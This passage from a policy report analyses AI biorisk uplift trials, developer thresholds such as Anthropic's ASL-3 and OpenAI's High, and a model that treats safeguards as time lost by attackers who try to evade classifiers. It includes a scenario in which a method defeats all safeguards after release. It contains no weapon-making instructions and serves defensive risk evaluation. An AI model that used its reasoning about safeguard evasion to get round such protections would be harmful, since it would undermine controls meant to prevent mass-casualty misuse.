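- If the trial tested only a safeguarded model, do not use its result for the pre-mitigation model.
- If the trial is more than six months old, or newer models no longer make the mistakes it recorded, keep its internet-only success rate but stop using its upper limit for uplift.

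The six-month cutoff matches how often Righetti would repeat trials. It is a convention, since nobody has measured how quickly results become outdated. Under this rule, the upper limit of 6.9 percentage points from Active Site's trial expired in February 2026, but the internet-only rate of 6.6% is still usable. Experts now have to estimate the upper end of the uplift range for current models.

Righetti proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year alongside the benchmarks that developers run on each new model. The benchmarks would cover models released between trials, and each trial would check whether the benchmark scores still reflect what people can do. One trial could test several models. If decision-makers needed evidence constantly, researchers could keep recruiting participants as new models came out.

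Two trials a year at Active Site's cost would come to $3.8 million. Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, $2.9 million. Developers can rerun benchmarks cheaply, but models surpass experts on most of them within months. Righetti thinks people who can run human trials are scarcer than money, and suggests that AI companies pool their funding or that government institutes take on the work.

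Repeated trials would also help with small samples. Four trials of Active Site's size, with the same tasks and recruitment, would provide about 300 internet-only participants and a much more precise estimate of unaided success. Each AI group would still be small, because the models would differ between trials.

The proposal suits only releases that a developer can reverse, and even frequent trials come too late for deciding when to start building safeguards. Righetti notes that recent classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that waited for a worrying result would have to delay its release or release without safeguards. Forecasts of future uplift are therefore better for deciding when to begin work, and trials are better for deciding when the safeguards must work reliably. Starting early also lets developers use feedback from users to reduce the number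 of legitimate scientific questions that a safeguard blocks.

### Experts as translators of trial results

Experts can also estimate how much an increase in the success rates measured in a trial would raise the chance of a real outbreak. Parry and colleagues collected such estimates before and after their panel learned the results of Active Site's trial.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered a second one that gave them the trial's results. Their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues write in their summary that most forecasters revised their estimates down slightly, but by their own counts 26 lowered them, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, and six lowered their estimates.

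The forecasters cut their estimates of novices' ability to make a complete virus much more than their estimates of outbreak risk. That is reasonable if they think most of the risk comes from accidents and from people who are not novices.

An analyst can convert a measured uplift into added risk using the panel's forecasts for a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. The median forecast of yearly risk was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, the same share as without AI, and 0.7% if 25% did. Each extra percentage point of success therefore adds about 0.02 percentage points of yearly risk.

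The panel reacted much less to the real trial. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed and learned that 5.2% had, a difference of 22 points. Its risk estimate fell by 0.1 points from 0.3%, or about 0.005 points per point of success. At 0.02 points of risk per point of success, the estimate would have fallen by 0.44 points, more than its starting value.

Part of the gap arises because the trial tested models from 2025, whereas the risk estimate was for 2028, and a poor result for old models is weak evidence about later ones. Some of it may arise because people react more strongly to a hypothetical number than to a real finding, or because medians do not track individual forecasters. Until someone resolves this, the conversion rate should be given as a range from 0.005 to 0.02. At those rates, a true uplift of 6.9 points, the upper limit for mid-2025 models, would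 add between 0.03 and 0.14 percentage points of yearly risk.

A conversion rate applies only to the trial for which experts gave it. Righetti estimates that a ten-point gain in a laboratory trial would add 0.85 percentage points of yearly risk, and the median reviewer's figures imply 0.5. The panel's steeper rate gives 0.2 for the same gain. But participants in Righetti's trial would have to make an influenza virus, and the AI would also have to help produce satisfactory attack plans. This is harder than completing Active Site's three core tasks, so success should imply more risk.

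### What developers did when the evidence was inconclusive

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before Active Site's trial began. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force let Anthropic deploy a model with its ordinary protections, known as AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), if the model was sufficiently far from a danger threshold. A model past the threshold needed ASL-3, which adds stronger security against model theft and classifiers that block dangerous requests and replies. The threshold for weapons was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain weapons and use them.

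In Anthropic's planning trial, the internet-only group averaged 25% of the maximum score and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. The result was below this threshold, but the company judged it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3.

The small size of the trial supports that judgement. Anthropic reports both averages as plus or minus 13 points. If 13 points is the standard deviation and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 1.8 to 3.6, and the line of 2.8 is well inside it. The same calculation for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 gives about 1.2 to 2.5, entirely below the line, and Anthropic left that model at ASL-2.

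Other evidence on Opus 4 was mixed. It scored 0.83 and 0.72 on two long virology tasks. Anthropic treated scores above 0.8 on these tasks as a sign that a model had crossed the threshold. But Opus 4 beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below the mark for concern of 27. Every participant in the planning trial also made at least one critical error.

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections, it said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed them. Its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution, and using the safeguards early gave it time to refine them. It said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked whether evaluations like these measure how much a model could help amateurs develop biological weapons.

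In June 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the "High" risk classification (Fortune, 2025), and the company named "novice uplift" as its concern. It later classified ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for its user, as High in biology. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls this a precautionary approach. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks.

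In 2026, OpenAI applied similar reasoning to cyber attacks. It considered test results and expert assessments, then announced that it could not rule out that a model had reached "Critical", the level above High.

Both companies thus treated a model as possibly above the threshold unless they could show it was below. This is a sensible way to decide whether to switch on a safeguard that can be relaxed later, but it does not produce an uplift estimate. An ASL-3 or High label means only that the developer could not rule out serious uplift.

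### The rules in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, describes the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons in words, without an uplift figure. It recommends that developers whose models reach that threshold make a "strong argument" that the models will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also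 acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes a good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should eventually judge the arguments.

This flexibility lets a developer respond to new evidence, such as agents that make a chatbot trial irrelevant. But outsiders then have a harder time telling whether the developer has changed its standard to suit a result.

Trials have a limited role in these decisions. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still listed the 2.8 threshold, but it gave the result for Opus 4 because the company had not repeated the trial with the newer Opus 4.6. Anthropic reserved its more expensive uplift trials for models below the frontier, where the result could decide between ASL-2 and ASL-3. The strongest models got ASL-3 protections anyway. This is an efficient way to choose safeguards, but it means that anyone estimating a frontier model's uplift has to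 work from old data. Anthropic did run a planning trial with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

The same report calls the contribution of Anthropic's models to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". Anthropic says it is hard to convert test scores into help for a real attacker, partly because attackers' skills are uncertain and experts disagree about tacit knowledge. To support its view that AI could materially raise the likelihood of attacks, Anthropic cites Righetti's model, which takes most of its parameters from expert judgement.

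### Where the numerical thresholds came from

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 attributes its thresholds to "our threat analysis", which indicated that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk and that 2.8 or less would be acceptable. Anthropic does not show the calculation in the card and says only that its best estimates of how trial results translate into real-world uplift rely on a probabilistic model.

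No AI could have reached the upper threshold in the trial. The internet-only group averaged 25%, so even perfect scores for everyone with AI would have produced a ratio of only 4. Anthropic also gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the average scores, it was impossible to reach too, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. A threshold expressed as a ratio needs checking against the internet-only score before anyone relies on it.

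OpenAI's High threshold for biology requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021, but does not set a number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the policy, objects that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to create a threat or 100% of them. Among the 20 million science and engineering graduates in Righetti's model, those percentages equal 2,000 people and all 20 million.

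Gupta and colleagues explain more of their choices. They chose two of Amazon's cut-offs, including the one for expert-level instruction, in discussion with subject experts, and calculated others from the record of past plots. They expect researchers will need to recalibrate these values as the baseline capabilities of AI models improve.

Righetti comes closest to deriving a threshold from harm. In the main scenario, the ten-point laboratory gain and satisfactory attack plans add 12,000 expected deaths a year. Righetti values these deaths at about $100 billion and says this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The reviewers' medians imply 6,000 extra deaths, or about $50 billion at the same value per death, so the same trial result would not meet that definition on their figures.

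So even a decision based on a trial depends on experts to judge how much uplift is too much. A developer can at least make that judgment explicit by choosing a tolerable level of added risk and working backwards to an uplift threshold. Suppose it accepts 0.1 percentage points of extra yearly outbreak risk. With the panel's steeper conversion rate, the threshold is a gain of 5 percentage points in a trial like Active Site's, and with the shallower rate it is 20 points. If 6.6% succeed without AI, detecting a 5-point gain with 80% probability takes about 400 people per group, while detecting a 20-point gain takes about 40. A trial of Active Site's size could reliably detect the 20-point gain but not the 5-point one.

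## Working out what the choice does to a safeguard's value

The simple formula for a safeguard's value takes the success rate with safeguards as given. Clymer and colleagues calculate that rate in their full model by treating a safeguard as something that takes up attackers' time. UK AISI, where three of the paper's six authors work, describes the model as the link between safeguard tests and estimates of real-world risk.

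### Safeguards as lost time

The model has seven inputs:

- *a*, the number of attempts per year, where an attempt means that a novice spends more than two weeks on it (threat experts)
- *D*, the damage per success (threat experts)
- *f(t)*, the spread of time that attackers are willing to invest (threat experts)
- *p*<sub>none</sub>*(t)*, the chance of success after time *t* without the AI (threat experts)
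- *p*<sub>pre</sub>*(t)*, the same chance with the pre-mitigation model (threat experts, using capability tests)
- *Q*, the number of harmful requests an attacker makes per unit of time (threat experts, using capability tests)
- *E(r)*, the extra time it takes to get *r* requests past the safeguards (red teams)

The yearly risk without AI is:

**R<sub>none</sub> = a × D × ∫ p<sub>none</sub>(t) f(t) dt**

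The integral is the average success rate, with each length of time weighted by the share of attackers who invest it. The same formula gives the risks with the unsafeguarded and safeguarded AI, using the success curve for each. The paper's equation for R<sub>none</sub> has a misprint, with p<sub>pre</sub> where its definitions require p<sub>none</sub>. Using the equation as printed would give a lower risk with a safeguarded AI than with no AI.

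The curve for the safeguarded AI comes from shifting the unsafeguarded one:

**p<sub>post</sub>(r/Q + E(r)) = p<sub>pre</sub>(r/Q)**

Suppose an attacker needs two months to make a set of requests and use the answers, and the safeguards add one month. After three months, this attacker has the same chance of success as an attacker without safeguards would have after two.

Clymer and colleagues use "uplift" for R<sub>post</sub> − R<sub>none</sub>, the added risk that remains despite the safeguards. The value of the safeguards is R<sub>pre</sub> − R<sub>post</sub>.

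Righetti's estimates of how long attackers persist, and the success rates that surveyed experts gave for graduates without AI, can illustrate the model. Suppose that nobody succeeds in less than three months, that two years of unaided work gives a 12% chance of success, and that AI halves the time needed. The last two columns compare a safeguard that adds half an hour to every hour of work with one that adds one month at the start.

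| Time invested | Share of attackers | Internet only | Unsafeguarded AI | Half an hour lost per hour | One month lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 68% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 months | 16% | 0.8% | 3.5% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 6 months | 8% | 3.5% | 7% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| 12 months | 8% | 7% | 12% | 8.7% | 11.2% |
| Average | | 0.97% | 2.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

The first safeguard removes two thirds of the uplift and the second removes 40%. Losing a month matters much more to someone who gives up after three months than to someone who works for a year. The share of uplift that a safeguard removes therefore depends on how patient attackers are, which red teams can't measure.

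A risk ratio taken from a trial can also mislead, as the example shows. AI multiplies the chance of success by 4.4 at three months but by only 1.7 at twelve months, and the average over all attackers is 2.1. An analyst who applied the 4.4 from a three-month trial to every attacker would estimate three times the true uplift.

The shifted curve can also fall below the internet-only curve. If evasion took three times as long as the work, an attacker using the AI would do worse than one using only the internet, and the formula would give negative uplift. A sensible attacker would stop using the AI, so the analyst should use whichever curve is higher at each point.

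Some of the model's assumptions are conservative and understate a safeguard's value. Red teamers may start with the easiest requests, for example, while a real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order. Other assumptions, such as that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes, could overstate or understate it.

Safeguards can also fail after release. Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens when a method that defeats all of them suddenly appears. With their illustrative numbers, risk takes three months to cross the developer's threshold, because attackers need time to use the model's help. A developer that responds within a month would keep risk below the threshold, but that response would be too slow for attacks that take days.

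### Combining the forecast and the trial

An analyst who doesn't completely trust either the forecast or the trial can combine their estimates. If the estimates are ratios, the analyst should combine their logarithms, because a doubling and a halving are then equally far from no effect. Each estimate gets a weight of 1 divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation), so the more precise estimate counts for more.

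The panel's forecast for Active Site's trial implies a ratio of 2.25. Nobody knows how far such forecasts usually miss, so the calculation uses an assumed standard deviation of 0.6 on the log scale, which gives the true ratio a 95% chance of lying between 0.7 and 7.3. The trial's pooled estimate for a typical task is 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, and this one has a width of 1.26 on the log scale, so its standard deviation is about 0.32.

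| | Ratio | Log of ratio | Standard deviation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 2.25 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 2.8 |
| Trial | 1.42 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 9.6 |
| Combined | 1.57 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 12.4 |
| Trial at half weight | 1.42 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 4.8 |
| Combined, trial at half weight | 1.68 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 7.6 |

The combined ratio is 1.57, with an interval of 0.90 to 2.75. The trial supplies 78% of the weight. The combined ratio would rise to 1.8 if the analyst were more confident in the forecast and used a standard deviation of 0.3, and would fall to 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1.

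The method requires the two sources to be independent. The panel made this forecast before anyone knew the trial's result, so it qualifies. The panel's later forecasts already take the trial into account, so combining them with the trial's result would count the trial twice.

The sources should also describe the same outcome, but they differ slightly. The panel predicted success on all three core tasks, while the 1.42 is for a single typical task. Using Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for the core tasks, 1.32, lowers the combined ratio to 1.48 (0.86 to 2.55). Using the registered result of 0.79, which involves no pooling, lowers it to 1.34 (0.58 to 3.1).

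Halving the trial's weight allows for the possibility that volunteers doing simplified tasks are a poor guide to attackers, which would make the trial's result less certain than its interval suggests. The change doubles the trial's variance and makes the combined ratio 1.68 (0.82 to 3.42). It also raises the forecast's share of the weight from 22% to 37%, even though doubts about the trial don't make the forecast more accurate, and forecasters expected far too many people to succeed with AI.

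A discount is also the wrong correction for the trial's age. The trial's age makes the estimate less certain, but Rodriguez and colleagues' findings suggest that newer models would help novices more. The forecast was also about mid-2025 models, so an adjustment for progress should multiply the combined ratio, not just the trial's. If newer models raise success by another 50%, the ratio of 1.68 becomes 2.5 (1.2 to 5.1). The factor of 1.5 is a guess, and an interval that accounted for that uncertainty would be wider.

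### From a ratio to deaths prevented

Righetti's model estimates that epidemics caused by lone attackers would kill about 2,000 people a year without AI. If AI multiplies everyone's laboratory success by 1.42 and changes nothing else, it adds 42% of that, or 840 deaths a year. The table applies each candidate ratio in the same way and assumes a safeguard that blocks 80% of the gain. The last column assumes that AI helps only people without a biology PhD, who account for 26% of the risk without AI.

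| Source of the ratio | Ratio | Deaths added per year | Deaths prevented | Prevented if AI helps only non-PhDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, pooled estimate | 1.42 | 840 | 670 | 180 |
| Combined | 1.57 | 1,140 | 910 | 240 |
| Combined, trial at half weight | 1.68 | 1,360 | 1,090 | 290 |
| Forecast | 2.25 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 520 |
| Trial, upper limit | 2.62 | 3,240 | 2,590 | 680 |
| Novices' test answers | 3.4 | 4,800 | 3,840 | 1,010 |

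Choosing the forecast over the trial triples the safeguard's value. The test answers in the last row come from Zhang and colleagues, and using them assumes that AI helps as much with lab work as with written questions. Mistaking their odds ratio of 4.16 for a risk ratio would raise the estimate of deaths prevented to about 5,060.

The last column is the fairer reading of the laboratory trial, which tested only novices. It cuts every estimate by about three quarters. Applying the trial's ratio to everyone assumes that AI helps trained biologists as much as novices, which no laboratory trial has tested.

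In Righetti's threshold scenario, AI adds 12,000 deaths a year, so a safeguard that blocked 80% of the gain would prevent 9,600. That is 14 times the figure based on the trial's 1.42. Righetti's scenario assumes a far more capable AI than the models Active Site tested, and harder tasks that include attack planning, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

Much of the 12,000 also comes from the extra attempts in Righetti's scenario. If the number of attempts stays fixed, the scenario adds about 6,500 deaths, and the safeguard prevents 5,200 of them. Doubling the PhDs' success rate accounts for about 1,500 of the 6,500, which is more than applying the trial's ratio to everyone adds.

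In this scenario, a safeguard that reduces attackers' success prevents only slightly less if it doesn't also discourage the extra attempts. If it blocks 80% of the gain in laboratory success and all the extra people still try, it removes about 77% of the added risk, because most of those extra people fail.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time from a starting case that applies the combined ratio of 1.57 to everyone. In that case, the safeguard prevents 910 deaths a year. The range for deaths without AI is Righetti's 90% range, and the range for the share blocked is illustrative.

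| Input | Range | Deaths prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year without AI | 146 to 35,000 | 70 to 16,000 |
| Risk ratio | 0.90 to 2.75 | 0 to 2,800 |
| Who benefits from AI | Non-PhDs only, or everyone | 240 or 910 |
| Attempts by non-PhDs | Unchanged, or doubled | 910 or 1,570 |
| Share of the gain blocked | 50% to 95% | 570 to 1,080 |

The number of deaths expected without AI affects a safeguard's estimated value far more than any other input, and it comes almost entirely from expert judgement. According to Righetti, most of the uncertainty comes from how many trained biologists would attempt an attack and from the small chance of an extremely deadly epidemic. A better uplift trial wouldn't reduce either uncertainty, but it would narrow the estimate of what fraction of the risk a safeguard can remove, which depends mainly on the risk ratio.

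Changing one input at a time can hide how inputs combine. Righetti varied two inputs for science and engineering graduates. Raising only their laboratory success rate, to 10%, left the total below 10,000 deaths a year. Raising only the share who make an attempt, to one in a million, left it below 33,000. Raising both took it above 100,000.

The choice between the median and the mean death toll affects the safeguard's value more than the choice between forecast and trial. Righetti calls the 2,000 "expected deaths", but it is the median of the simulated results. A comparison with costs needs the mean, which is much higher because a few simulated epidemics are enormous. If the results roughly follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on the log scale), Righetti's range implies a mean of about 8,000 deaths, four times the median. Using the mean would therefore increase the safeguard's value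 fourfold, compared with the threefold increase from using the forecast's ratio instead of the trial's.

### Which trial result would change the decision

Whether a new trial could change a decision depends on what the safeguard costs. Righetti values each death at about $8.75 million. A safeguard that blocks 80% of the gain pays for itself when the risk ratio exceeds:

**1 + cost ÷ (80% × deaths without AI × $8.75 million × share of risk from people the AI helps)**

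If we use the mean of 8,000 deaths and assume that AI helps only non-PhDs, a safeguard that costs $500 million a year in engineering and blocked work is worthwhile at any ratio above 1.03. Every central estimate in the table of ratios is well above that. To detect a ratio as small as 1.03 with 80% probability, a trial with the same internet-only success rate as Active Site's would need nearly 200,000 people per group. No realistic trial could therefore show that this safeguard isn't worthwhile, although a much lower estimate of deaths without AI could.

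A package that costs $7 billion a year, perhaps because it makes legitimate biologists prove who they are before they get answers, breaks even at a ratio of about 1.5. The trial's estimate of 1.42 is just below that, and both combined estimates are just above. Whether the package is worth its cost therefore depends on which estimate is used, and a new trial could reverse the result.

Suppose Active Site repeats its trial with 2026 models and groups of the same size. If five people succeed in each group, adding the result lowers the estimate from 1.68 to 1.46, just below break-even. If 19 succeed with AI and four without it, roughly the fivefold uplift that Parry and colleagues asked their panel to imagine, the estimate instead rises to 2.3.

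That second figure is too low, because a strong result for new models shouldn't be averaged with a weak one for old models. If the analyst drops the 2025 trial and combines only the forecast with the new result, the estimate is 3.4. If the new result is instead five successes in each group, the same method gives 1.5, right at break-even. The analyst should decide whether to keep the 2025 trial before the repeat trial is run, since that choice could determine the decision.

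A trial with trained biologists could matter more, because PhDs account for about three quarters of the risk without AI. If AI raised their laboratory success rate from Righetti's 20% to 34%, the same package would prevent about 3,300 deaths a year from attacks by PhDs alone. That benefit would be worth $29 billion, four times the package's cost. A trial with about 150 trained biologists per group would have an 80% chance of detecting such a rise, if researchers could recruit that many.
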